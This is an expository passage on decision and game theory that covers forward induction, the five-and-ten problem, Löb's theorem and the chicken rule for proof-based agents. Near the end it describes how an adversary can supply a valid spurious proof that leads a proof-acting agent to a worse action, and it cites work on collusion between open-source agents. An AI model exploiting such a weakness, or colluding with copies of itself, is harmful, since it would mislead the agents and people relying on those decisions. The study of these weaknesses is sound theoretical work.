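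This is a sequential equilibrium, and so is the outcome in which Ann enters and both go East. Myerson's requirement that worse mistakes be much rarer also allows the first equilibrium. If Bob is going West, Ann loses 1 by entering and going West, and 2 by entering and going East, so Bob should consider East the much less likely mistake.

With independent trembles, Bob continues to believe that Ann expects West, so he concludes that she entered by mistake. If he uses forward induction instead, he concludes that she must expect East, because he continues to believe that she acts on purpose.

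A less extreme Bob would give both explanations some weight. Let *d* be the probability, before the game, that Ann enters deliberately and then goes East. Let *c* be the probability that she enters carelessly and is then equally likely to go either way. Once she has entered, the probability that she goes East is

(*d* + *c*/2) / (*d* + *c*)

Going East is better for Bob if this probability is above 3/4, which is exactly when *d* is greater than *c*. So he should follow the forward induction argument if he thinks deliberate entry is more common than careless entry.

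Strong belief in Ann's rationality has the same effect as treating *c* as infinitely smaller than *d*, which is hard to justify as a general rule. Gonçalves and colleagues found that people make mistakes even in very simple choices, so Bob has reason to take carelessness seriously. Deliberate entry could still be more common than careless entry in this game, because entering gives Ann a chance of getting 3, but that depends on how many people in her position expect East.

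### Judging only the moves still to come

Andrés Perea set out a theory of common belief in future rationality in *Belief in the opponents' future rationality*. In this theory, a player always believes that the others will choose rationally now and later, that they always believe the same about everyone else, and so on. Players may believe anything about earlier choices, so they do not have to find a reason for a surprising move. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (2010) treats the theory as a basic form of backward induction, because sequential equilibrium has the same forward-looking condition but adds assumptions about players having correct and shared beliefs.

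In the outside-option game, this theory lets Bob choose either East or West. After Ann enters, either move could be rational for her, depending on what she expects him to do, and he need not consider whether that expectation would also explain why she entered. Before the game, Ann can expect either reply from Bob, so she may stay out, or enter and go East. If she enters, they might fail to match and get nothing. Forward induction, by contrast, allows only the outcome (3, 1).

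The difference can be sharper than this. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use a game of Reny's, retold here with Ann and Bob, that looks like a longer centipede:

| Node | Player | Result of taking | Result of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | (3, 0) | Bob moves |
| 2 | Bob | (1, 2) | Ann moves again |
| 3 | Ann | (2, 1) | Bob moves again |
| 4 | Bob | (0, 3) | (4, 0) |

Under backward induction, Bob would take at node 4, so Ann would take at node 3 to get 2 instead of 0. Bob would therefore take at node 2 to get 2 instead of 1, and Ann takes at node 1 to get 3.

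Suppose Ann passes at node 1 and Bob looks for a reason. She gave up 3, so she can't be planning to take at node 3 for 2. Her pass is rational only if she is counting on Bob to pass at node 4, which would give her 4 but require him to give up 3. Bob concludes that she is rational but has misjudged him. He expects her to pass at node 3, so he passes at node 2 and plans to take at node 4 for 3. Ann foresees that if she passes at node 1, she can get at most 2, by taking at node 3, so she takes at node 1 for 3.

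Both theories predict that Ann takes at once, but they imply opposite beliefs about what she would do at node 3, and therefore opposite choices for Bob at node 2.

Battigalli proved more generally that extensive-form rationalizability always leads to the backward induction outcome if everyone sees every earlier move and there are no relevant ties. A relevant tie occurs when a player's move separates two endings that give that player the same payoff. *On the outcome equivalence of backward induction and extensive form rationalizability* (Heifetz and Perea, 2015) gives a more direct proof, and *Why forward induction leads to the backward induction outcome* (Perea, 2018) gives another. Under the same two conditions, common belief in future rationality also leads to the backward induction outcome. Battigalli's theorem does not cover the outside-option game, because Ann and Bob choose between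 East and West without seeing each other's choice.

Reny's game also shows why theorists can't always obtain forward induction by adding conditions to sequential equilibrium. In the game's only sequential equilibrium, Bob takes at node 2, so no added condition could select one in which he passes there. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* makes the same point with a different game.

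Forward induction is also sensitive to where a game begins. If Reny's game started at node 2, Bob would take under both theories, because he would expect Ann to take after him. If he then learned that Ann had given up 3 to get there, forward induction would reverse his choice. Meier and Perea (2024), in *Forward Induction in a Backward Inductive Manner*, object to such reversals. They apply strong rationalizability in a backward inductive way, so that learning about earlier moves can refine a player's reasoning but never completely overturn it. Their results also imply that, in general, the backward approach allows every outcome that strong rationalizability allows.

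Bonanno's *An epistemic characterization of generalized backward induction* (2013) shows that the backward approach does not require a full set of hypothetical beliefs. His models contain no strategies and include only the beliefs that players actually have when they move. Players choose rationally, believe that later players will do so, believe that those players will believe the same, and so on. To compare the available actions, a player about to move must still believe that they might take any one of them. Battigalli and Siniscalchi leave players' beliefs about themselves out of their model because their results concern only beliefs about opponents. They therefore do not consider forward induction applied to oneself.

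### Too few explanations, or too many

Some moves have no rational explanation, such as Ann's pass at node 1 in the version of the three-move centipede where taking there gives her 4. If she passed, strong belief in her rationality would no longer restrict what Bob expects her to do at node 3, so he could rationally take or pass. Common belief in future rationality ignores past moves and is more restrictive here, because it would still require Bob to expect her to take at node 3, and therefore to take himself.

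In other games, a surprising move has several rational explanations. In the market-entry example, both weak and strong firms would enter if they expected the incumbent to collude. The incumbent therefore cannot tell by looking for a reason which kind of firm has entered, and it can keep believing that nine out of ten entrants are weak.

The intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed for games where one player's move may reveal private information, does not help here either. Under this criterion, someone who sees an unexpected move should rule out any type of player who could only have done worse by making it than in equilibrium. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that the criterion corresponds to strong belief that the sender is rational, expects the equilibrium responses to equilibrium moves, and is initially certain that the receiver is rational. In the market-entry example,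 both kinds of firm could gain by entering, so the incumbent can rule out neither.

### Which beliefs the players take for granted

The prediction that Ann enters also depends on which beliefs the model contains. *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) illustrates this with a social convention. In the game above, the equivalent convention is that Bob would go West to get his preferred payoff of 3. If everyone takes this for granted, the model includes no type of Ann who thinks he might go East. The paper calls this the "lady's choice convention" because the player in Bob's position is a woman in its version.

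Entering now gives Ann at most 1, so every rational type of Ann stays out. If she entered, Bob could not explain it, because nobody in this society holds the only belief that would make entry rational. He could therefore expect her to go West, and go West himself. Common strong belief in rationality still holds, but it now leads to the outcome that forward induction was supposed to rule out.

The convention restricts only Ann's beliefs about Bob, yet it replaces the original prediction with another. Theorists normally expect an added assumption to eliminate predictions without creating new ones. Under strong belief, however, a player no longer has to believe an explanation for a move once it has been ruled out, so new predictions can appear. Catonini (2018), in *On non-monotonic strategic reasoning*, notes that the predictions with and without such restrictions may have nothing in common.

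Battigalli and Friedenberg identify everything that common strong belief in rationality could imply across all such models. The possible predictions are pairs of strategy sets, one for each player. Each strategy in a player's set must be optimal given some belief that strongly believes the other player's set, and the player's set must also include every other strategy that is optimal given that belief. The outside-option game has three such pairs:

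- Ann enters and goes East, and Bob goes East.
- Ann stays out, and Bob would go West.
- Ann stays out, and Bob might go either way.

Applying forward induction therefore requires knowing something about the players' shared background as well as the game tree. The complete model is a reasonable choice for two strangers with no convention to draw on. But if people in Ann's position have always yielded to people in Bob's, Bob can more reasonably treat her entry as a mistake.

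In some models, common strong belief in rationality is impossible. For example, it is never rational for Ann to enter and go West. If every type of Bob were certain at the start that she would do this, no type of Bob could strongly believe that she is rational.

Not every restriction makes predictions jump in this way. Battigalli and Catonini (2024) prove in *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward-Induction Reasoning* that when players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, restricting only their initial beliefs about those payoffs makes the predictions more precise. The convention is different because it concerns what Bob will do.

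### Caution and the link to ranked beliefs

Under strong belief, a player may give some of the other player's strategies zero probability. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (De Vito, 2025) combines forward induction with caution by using infinitesimal probabilities. A player cautiously believes a claim if every strategy consistent with it is infinitely more likely than all the contradicting strategies combined. De Vito's version of strong belief requires the player to cautiously believe the claim at every point in the game where it could still be true.

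The best rationalization principle still applies. Each round requires players to be rational and cautious, and to believe, in line with this principle, that the others meet the requirements of the earlier rounds. De Vito proves that the strategies left after each round are exactly those left after the same number of rounds of deleting weakly dominated strategies. He also proves that this procedure is equivalent to Aviad Heifetz and colleagues' earlier definition of prudent rationalizability.

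Caution can conflict with the search for explanations. Suppose entering gave Ann 2 if Bob went East and 0 otherwise, while staying out still gave her 2. If she were certain that he would go East, entering would be as good as staying out, so she could rationally enter. If she were cautious, she would allow for some chance of West and stay out. After seeing her enter, Bob could therefore explain the move under ordinary strong belief, but not if he also assumes she is cautious. Prudent rationalizability puts caution first, so it rules out some explanations that extensive-form rationalizability allows.

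De Vito's approach combines the traditions of strong belief and assumption, the condition behind *Admissibility in Games*. Strong belief uses conditional probability systems and assumption uses lexicographic lists, but both describe a player who holds on to a hypothesis for as long as possible. *The relationship between strong belief and assumption* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2023) shows how to convert one kind of belief into the other, and when a claim held in one sense is also held in the other.

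Strong belief and assumption differ mainly in whether the player has to consider every way a claim could be true. Suppose Ann has three possible plans, *a*, *b* and *c*, and Bob can learn only whether she chose *c*. He is certain that she chose *a* unless he learns that she chose *c*. He therefore strongly believes that she chose *a* or *b*, because he is certain of this whenever it could be true. But he does not assume it, because *b* has zero probability at every level of his list.

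If Bob's conditional beliefs have full support, which excludes cases like this one, converting them into a list turns every claim he strongly believes into one he assumes. The conversion also requires that if he has beliefs for two pieces of evidence, he has one for learning that at least one of them is true, and that if he has a belief for a piece of evidence, he has one for its opposite. Game trees generally don't provide all of these beliefs, because players form beliefs only for evidence they might observe. In the outside-option game, for example, Bob has to choose after learning that Ann entered, but never after learning that she stayed out.

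## What changes when the unchosen action is one's own

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that follows EDT and is certain that it will take the five has the same difficulty as Bob after Ann's pass. To evaluate the ten, it needs the probability of each possible payoff *x* given that it takes the ten:

P(payoff is *x* | takes ten) = P(payoff is *x* and takes ten) / P(takes ten)

This is zero divided by zero for every *x*, so the expected utility of the ten is undefined.

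A working program still has to compare the two options, so it may put some arbitrary number in the gap. What it does next depends on that number and on what it was certain of:

| Value given to the option it is certain it won't take | Certain it will take $5 | Certain it will take $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | takes $5, as predicted | takes $10, as predicted |
| $7 | takes $10, contrary to prediction | takes $10, as predicted |
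| $20 | takes $10, contrary to prediction | takes $5, contrary to prediction |

If an agent assigns $0 to the action it is predicted not to take, either prediction is self-fulfilling, including the prediction that it will take $5 instead of $10. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes both possibilities. Assigning $7 to that action leads to the right choice, but a designer would have to know the payoffs to pick that value.

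The bad outcome depends on the agent assigning exactly zero probability to taking the ten. If the agent assigns it any positive probability ε, and correctly believes that taking the ten brings $10, the expected payoff of taking it is 10ε/ε, or $10. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* therefore calls the bad equilibrium "extremely unstable".

The philosopher Alexander Pruss points out that the difficulty affects every perfectly rational agent. In *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events* (2026), he considers an agent that is sure to choose whichever of two acts has the higher conditional expected utility. The agent has zero probability of choosing the worse act, so that act's conditional expected utility is undefined, and the agent can't make the comparison that was supposed to rule it out.

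Pruss is not entirely satisfied with the reply that real agents are imperfect and always have some chance of choosing badly. Someone choosing between a donut and a year of torture may have no chance of choosing the torture, yet the choice seems rational. Good's theorem, which concerns the value of information, raises another difficulty because it is usually interpreted as a claim about perfectly rational agents. Under certain independence conditions, such an agent can expect to do at least as well with more information as with less. This is false of imperfect agents. Pruss suggests treating a perfectly rational agent as the limit of agents that make fewer and fewer mistakes, which is the idea behind trembles, but would prefer not to need this approach.

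### How this differs from being surprised by someone else

Bob's belief about what Ann would do at node 3 doesn't make her do it, but an agent's belief that it will take the five-dollar bill helps cause it to do so. A bad belief can therefore be self-confirming. Something similar happens in the market-entry game, where the incumbent's belief that entrants are weak goes untested because firms anticipate it and stay out. That requires a second player, while the choice between the two bills involves only one agent.

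The agent also doesn't have to observe the move it has ruled out. Bob would have new evidence to respond to, but the agent only has to suppose that it takes the ten, and it can go wrong by treating that supposition as evidence. If it really did take the ten unexpectedly, it might sensibly conclude that it was malfunctioning, but that is a poor reason to think that the ten is worth less than the five.

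Finally, the move may be logically impossible. Ann's pass is unexpected, but Bob can include it in his secondary belief because there is a consistent description of the game in which she passes. But a deterministic program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the program returns "five", there is no possible state in which it returns "ten" for that input. Even a lexicographic list with full support can't give positive probability to an event that contains no possible states.

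### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

Some philosophers would reject the problem's starting point, because they think an agent can't be certain what it will do while it is still deciding. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes two versions. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent assigns none of its options a probability of zero or one. The strong thesis, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, is that the agent assigns them no probabilities at all.

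Spohn's main argument is that no betting rate, and therefore no probability, describes an agent's attitude to its own choice. If someone's probability for an event is 2/3, a fair bet on it costs two thirds of the prize, whatever the size of the prize. But when an agent bets on its own action, whether it should accept depends on the size of the prize as well as the odds. Suppose the agent with the two bills can bet that it will take the five. If the bet costs $12 and pays $18, accepting it and taking the five brings $5 + $6 = $11, which beats the ten. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, the same plan brings only $7, so the agent should decline, even though the odds are the same.

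Levi reaches the same conclusion in another way. Suppose the agent can bet on taking the ten, for a prize of $1. It can make sure it wins, so it loses nothing by paying up to $1 for the bet. If betting rates measure probabilities, it must be certain that it will take the ten. But Levi holds that an option is available only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility, so the five would no longer be available. By the same reasoning, only the best options would be available in any choice, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

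Rabinowicz replies that an agent may be willing to take the ten and the bet together without being willing to take the bet on its own. Likewise, a motorist may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he has some doubt that he will swerve. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that an agent choosing both together cannot have this doubt, and that an agent who has it is predicting rather than deliberating.

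Rabinowicz and Levi agree on more than this exchange suggests. Rabinowicz accepts that bets can't measure an agent's probabilities for its current options, because the offer of a bet changes what the agent is likely to do. Levi accepts that an agent could have such probabilities without contradicting itself, as long as it doesn't use them to calculate expected values, but he calls them a "useless epiphenomenon". They mainly disagree about whether probabilities that can't guide bets are worth having.

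Rabinowicz thinks it can be useful for an agent to assign probabilities to its own choices while deliberating, since it might save effort by spending less time on options it is unlikely to choose. He also asks what harm these probabilities do. An agent may have had good evidence yesterday about what it would choose today, and it is hard to see why that evidence should stop counting when deliberation begins.

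The five-and-ten problem shows one way an agent's probabilities for its own options can do harm, but only when an option has probability zero. As Spohn observed, if every option has positive probability, changing those probabilities need not affect the expected utility conditional on each option. The problem therefore supports something like the weak thesis but gives no reason to accept the strong one. Even Levi's version of the weak thesis would not solve the problem, because it allows an option to have probability zero and still be a serious possibility, just as the proportion of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses could conceivably never settle at one half. The agent would then regard the ten as available but could not calculate its value by the usual formula.

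The agent could have a conditional probability that did not come from the formula. To defend EDT against the strong thesis, Rabinowicz suggests that an agent might have beliefs about what would follow each act but none about which act it will choose. A conditional probability system could supply such beliefs, but a system on which taking the ten is worth $0 is as coherent as one on which it is worth $10.

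Alan Hájek rejects the thesis more firmly. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, he answers arguments for it based on agency, betting and decision theory, and proposes several theoretical uses for probabilities of one's own options. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) objects that he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis. Liu and Price defend the thesis as a consequence of people's special access to their own current states of mind.

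### Keeping the prediction out of the reasons

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, offers a different argument for Levi's and Spohn's conclusions. An agent's reasons for choosing an action can refer to the action, but not to the fact that the agent is choosing it, except where someone else's beliefs about the choice matter. Breaking this rule makes the reasoning circular, like a sentence that describes its own truth.

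In Gaifman's main example, Eve is deciding whether to lend a friend money. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predictions, warns her that he probably won't repay it, and adds that Eve will lend it anyway. Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8, which makes the expected utility of lending −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing would prove Cassandra's second prediction wrong. If that reduced the weight to 0.7, the expected utility of lending would rise to 0.36, and she should lend. Lending would restore Cassandra's credibility and make refusing look better again.

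Gaifman contrasts Cassandra with Jonah, who gives advice and correctly predicts that people will take it. Taking his advice makes him look more reliable, which seems to be a further reason to take it, so his prediction supports itself, as in the top row of the table. Cassandra's prediction makes either choice look wrong once Eve has made it, as in the bottom row. In both cases, Gaifman's solution is that the person choosing should ignore the adviser's prediction about that choice. By the same rule, the agent should judge what the ten is worth without using its certainty that it will take the five.

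*Can Free Choice Be Known?* (Gilboa, 1993) draws a similar lesson for formal models. Gilboa starts from an argument that identical rational players should cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and concludes that theorists should be careful not to assume people know their own choices. He limits this warning to the moment of choosing. Someone can be sure they won't jump out of a window tomorrow, because tomorrow's decision belongs, in effect, to a different agent.

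### Two ways to model the choice

In most models of games, players do know their own choices, so theorists need another way to compare the alternatives. Hyun Song Shin proposed one in *Counterfactuals and a theory of equilibrium in games* (1992). He began with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the standard form of EDT, in which an act is a proposition that the agent makes true. The agent's acts are then part of the description of the world, and the agent assigns probabilities to them as it does to everything else.

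Shin departs from Jeffrey in how a player evaluates an act that she is certain she won't choose. As Bonanno explains in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, each of Shin's states describes a player's beliefs, including certainty about her own choice and a probability distribution over the other players' choices. To evaluate another act, the player considers the closest state in which she is certain of choosing it. Shin defines closeness so that the player's beliefs about the others are the same in that state as in the original one.

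In Bonanno's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets 3 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. A player who cooperates gets 2 if the other cooperates and 0 if the other defects. Suppose Ann is certain that she will defect and thinks Bob will cooperate with probability *q*. Defecting is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. In the closest state where she cooperates, *q* is unchanged, so cooperating is worth 2*q*. Defecting is better by 1, and she never has to divide by the probability that she cooperates, which is zero. Shin proves that this test of rationality always agrees with the usual one.

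Eduardo Zambrano's 2004 theory drops the assumption that a player's beliefs about the other players stay fixed when she considers a different action. It judges a choice by the beliefs she would have in the closest state where she chose differently. In an example of Bonanno's, a player expects her opponent to make a move that gives her 0 for her chosen action and 1 for the alternative. If she had chosen the alternative, she would have expected a different move, one that gives her 4 for the original action and 2 for the alternative. Zambrano's definition therefore counts her original choice as rational, although she believes it will bring her less.

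Shin's approach gives the right answer for the two bills if the agent keeps its beliefs about the money fixed and changes only its action. But the agent has to know which beliefs to keep. Under the rules of a game, players choose independently. An agent has no such rule when it must work out what depends on its action from its own model of the world. Bonanno argues that even in a game, it isn't necessarily irrational to believe that one's choice is correlated with another player's.

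Bonanno (2018), in *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games*, avoids counterfactuals in the same way as his earlier models without strategies. Each state specifies a complete course of play, and the model includes only the beliefs players hold before they choose, when every available action is still open. A player is irrational if she believes that the worst possible result of some other action is better than the best possible result of the action she goes on to take.

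In the two-bill example, the agent considers two states possible, one in which it takes the five and gets $5 and one in which it takes the ten and gets $10. It has these beliefs in both states, but it is rational only in the second. The agent can't know in advance that it will choose rationally, because it would then know what it was going to choose.

These models ensure that every option has a value, but not that the value is correct. Bonanno points out that they can show whether a player is right about the action she takes, but not about the actions she doesn't take. In Osborne's left-or-right game, the first player may go right because she expects the second player to respond to left by choosing (0, 0). She then counts as rational and as having correct beliefs, even if the second player would have chosen (2, 1). Bonanno excludes such cases by also requiring her to believe that later players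 will choose rationally. This helps with mistakes about other players, but not with mistakes about how the world works.

### A program that can read its own code

Bonanno's approach requires the agent to remain uncertain about its choice until it has compared the options. This is sometimes realistic for a program, because it usually can't discover its output by simulating itself completely. The simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the more general claim that even someone with full information about a free agent who does not randomise can't always predict what the agent will do.

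But a program may learn what it will choose before it chooses, without simulating itself completely. It might infer from its code that it always takes the larger amount, or find a record of what it did with exactly the same input. Another program might also predict its choice and tell it.

Knowing one's choice early can be harmless. Gaifman imagines someone who has settled on a way of choosing but is slow at arithmetic. A faster friend, who knows the person's preferences and estimates, tells them which option they will choose, and they take it without finishing the calculation. This is reasonable because the friend has done the same calculation. A program can use a prediction of its own choice in the same way if the prediction comes from a sound comparison of the options. The danger arises when the prediction is an input to that comparison, as when certainty about taking the five leaves the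 ten with no defined value.

A designer could try to hide the prediction from the part of the program that chooses. Rabinowicz describes a similar idea for people, in which one part of the mind predicts and another chooses. However, other beliefs can reveal the prediction. Suppose the ten will be in the agent's wallet tonight if and only if the agent takes it. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the ten will be there, it is committed to believing there is a 90% chance that it will take it. If it is certain that the wallet will be empty, it is again committed to giving taking the ten a probability of zero. The designer would have to hide every belief that the program could use to work out its choice, including many beliefs about the future that it might need for other purposes.

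A program that is uncertain which bill it will take can still undervalue the ten. It might give each option a probability of 1/2 but wrongly believe that the ten is counterfeit. Its uncertainty ensures only that it can calculate a value for each option. Exploration could correct the mistake by making the program sometimes take the ten. A program that reasons by proof may not remain uncertain, because Löb's theorem can allow it to prove that it will take the five before it has properly compared the two bills.

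## Agents that prove theorems about their own choice

A proof-based agent chooses its action using theorems instead of conditional probabilities. It has its own source code and the source code of a world program, which contains the agent's code and calculates the payoff. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes action *a*, the payoff is *u*", then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The proofs usually start from Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers strong enough to describe what programs do.

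In simple problems, the agent could avoid reasoning about itself by putting each action into the world program in turn and comparing the results. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, admits this, but wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe two identical programs playing a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Identical programs make the same choice, so PA proves that cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 1. The agent therefore cooperates, without having to be told where its copy is.

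However, "if" in these proofs has the same elementary logical meaning as in Bonanno's puzzle about $100, so an agent that can prove it won't take the ten can also prove that taking the ten brings $0, or any other amount. Such a claim is a spurious counterfactual, true only because the agent never takes the action. It does no harm if the agent can prove it only after choosing well, but sometimes the agent can prove it before choosing and chooses badly as a result.

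### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the theorem behind this failure in 1955. If PA can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then PA can prove *P*. With □ standing for "PA proves that", this is

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only when it can prove *P* anyway, even though mathematicians generally believe that everything PA proves is true. For example, let *P* be "0 = 1". Since PA can prove that 0 is not 1, proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would amount to proving that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA could then prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove that it is, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

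The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "if *L* is provable, then *P* is true." Suppose PA can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true". It can then reason as follows:

1. If *L* is provable, PA can also prove that *L* is provable, by checking the proof. Combining this with *L* gives a proof of *P*.
2. So if *L* is provable, *P* is provable, and therefore true by the assumption.
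3. Step 2 has just established *L*, so *L* is provable.
4. By step 2 again, *P* is true.

Löb's theorem matters here because it involves the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe, as Patrick LaVictoire explains in a passage quoted in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's researchers did much of the work on proof-based agents. Game theorists use logics of knowledge and belief, and Ahrenbach (2024) shows in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the most popular axioms for these logics also lead to a difficulty based on Löb's theorem when agents can reflect in a certain way on their own reasoning.

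Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let *P* be "both cooperate". If *P* is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and *P* is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves *P*, and both programs cooperate. A limited search for proofs can be enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies such a version to a similar program playing against itself.

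### How the agent proves that it should take the five

In the FairBots' case, a proof that makes itself true leads to a good outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, it leads to a bad one. In the version in *Embedded Agency*, the world program pays whatever amount the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof that taking the five brings *x* and taking the ten brings *y*, with *x* greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let *P* be the statement

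if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0.

The derivation has seven steps:

1. Suppose *P* is provable.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find a proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half of *P* is true because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. PA can prove this from the two programs' source code.
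6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *P*.
7. The agent finds a proof of *P* and takes the five.

Every step is valid, and *P* is true of this agent. More time to think would not help, because a longer search makes the agent more likely to find the proof. Some uncertainty about the situation would not necessarily help either. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that is 95% sure it is facing this problem can go through the same argument for the case in which it is.

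This agent treats the two bills differently, which *Embedded Agency* acknowledges is slightly unfair. It takes the five if it finds a suitable proof and otherwise takes the ten. An agent that looked for any proof about each action, starting with the shortest, would take the ten here, because "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10" follows almost immediately from the world program.

But the genuine proof is not always the shortest. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes a world program that performs a long calculation before paying out the $10. A genuine proof has to follow the calculation, but a spurious one can skip it because it only has to show that the agent never takes the $10. A designer who made the agent look first at actions that seemed likely to have short proofs could accidentally cause this failure.

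The same work shows that someone could also cause it on purpose. Its agent receives a proof from a separate program and acts on it if the proof is valid. The program looks only for a proof that the worse action is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. Checking the proof does not protect the agent, because the proof is valid. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) concludes more generally that an agent known to act on proofs about its own choice will take whatever action such a proof names, whether the agent found the proof or an adversary supplied it.

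According to Benson-Tilsen, the failure occurs only if the agent knows that it would find a proof of "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0" before any proof that the ten brings more. The existence of the first proof isn't enough. Not every agent can know this about both bills, because it could then prove both that it takes the five and that it takes the ten.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy, now called the chicken rule: if the agent can prove that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. The name comes from the idea of playing chicken with the universe, daring it to make the agent predictable. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built the rule into an agent that works in three steps:

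1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The halting oracle is an imaginary device that the agent uses to check whether a proof exists, so the agent never searches forever for a proof that does not exist.

The rule blocks the five-and-ten derivation at step 2. Suppose again that PA proves *P*, and therefore that taking the ten brings $0. PA also proves, directly from the world program, that taking the ten brings $10. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the ten, so PA proves that it doesn't. The chicken rule then makes the agent take the ten, which pays $10, so *P* is false. PA can no longer prove that *P* would be true if it were provable, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

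If PA proves only true statements, the rule never applies, because applying it would make one of PA's theorems false. The agent therefore finds only the genuine payoffs and takes the ten. Someone using stronger axioms than PA can predict this, but the agent can't, since it can't prove that PA is reliable.

Benson-Tilsen proved that, for a simple class of agents, something equivalent to this rule is the only way to guarantee the best choice. These agents check the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. If an agent can prove that it won't take an action, it can prove every payoff for that action, so it records whichever one it checks first. Suppose it checks $0 first for the ten and $5 first for the five. If it could prove that it won't take the ten, it would record $0 for the ten and $5 for the five, and so wouldn't take the ten. It follows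 by Löb's theorem that the agent won't take the ten.

The only order that works whatever the payoffs are is to check the highest possible payoff first for every action. Any action that the agent could prove it would not take would then look as good as possible, so the agent would take it. That would contradict the proof, so no such proof can exist. In the probabilistic version, valuing the rejected bill at $20 similarly made the agent act against its prediction, but an agent whose predictions are theorems can't make that prediction at all.

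The chicken rule resembles a tremble in that both prevent any action from being ruled out, even though the theorist doesn't expect to see the odd move. But a tremble has a probability, from which beliefs can be calculated using Bayes' rule, whereas the chicken rule only ensures that PA can't rule the action out. A slip in Selten's theory is also no evidence of what the player will do elsewhere, but if the chicken rule ever came into effect, it would show that PA had proved something false and so the agent's reasoning was unreliable. That would be more like the confusion that affects Ann's whole game than like one of her slips.

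A reader of Slepnev's post suggested using real trembles instead. The agent would reason as if each agent, including itself, had a small chance of being replaced by one that acts at random, and ask what becomes nearly certain as that chance shrinks. Slepnev replied that this works only if copies of the agent are replaced together. In the game between identical programs, suppose a player who cooperates while the other defects gets 0, and the agent is certain that both will defect. If replacements are independent, cooperating means the agent has been replaced but its copy almost certainly hasn't, so cooperating is worth about 0 and defecting about 1. If both are replaced by the same random choice, cooperating is worth 2. As in Selten's horse, the result depends on a detail of the trembles that the problem doesn't determine.

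Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the chicken rule, because it seems to make the agent sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its source code would keep the rule. In one framework that combines logic with probability, a similar rule might guarantee rejected actions only an infinitesimal probability. Their conditional expected utilities would still be defined, as they are with Blume and colleagues' infinitesimals, but the agent might not be able to learn anything about those actions from experience.

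### Alternatives in which arithmetic is different

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that needs no separate chicken rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checking for each whether PA proves that some action leads to it, and takes the first such action it finds. If it finds none, it takes a default action.

Suppose PA proved that this agent would not take some action. PA would then also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, so the agent would take either that action or another that provably leads to the best outcome. Taking the first action would contradict the proof. So if PA proves only truths, a spurious proof can exist only when the agent gets the best outcome anyway.

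This is a form of modal updateless decision theory. "Updateless" refers to a broader theory in which an agent does what would have seemed best before it made any observations. "Modal" refers to provability logic, which treats "PA proves that" as an operator, much as other modal logics treat "necessarily". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) argues that provability logic gives a framework for counterfactual reasoning. Provability logic also lets a computer work out what such agents will do, although no computer could run their unlimited proof searches.

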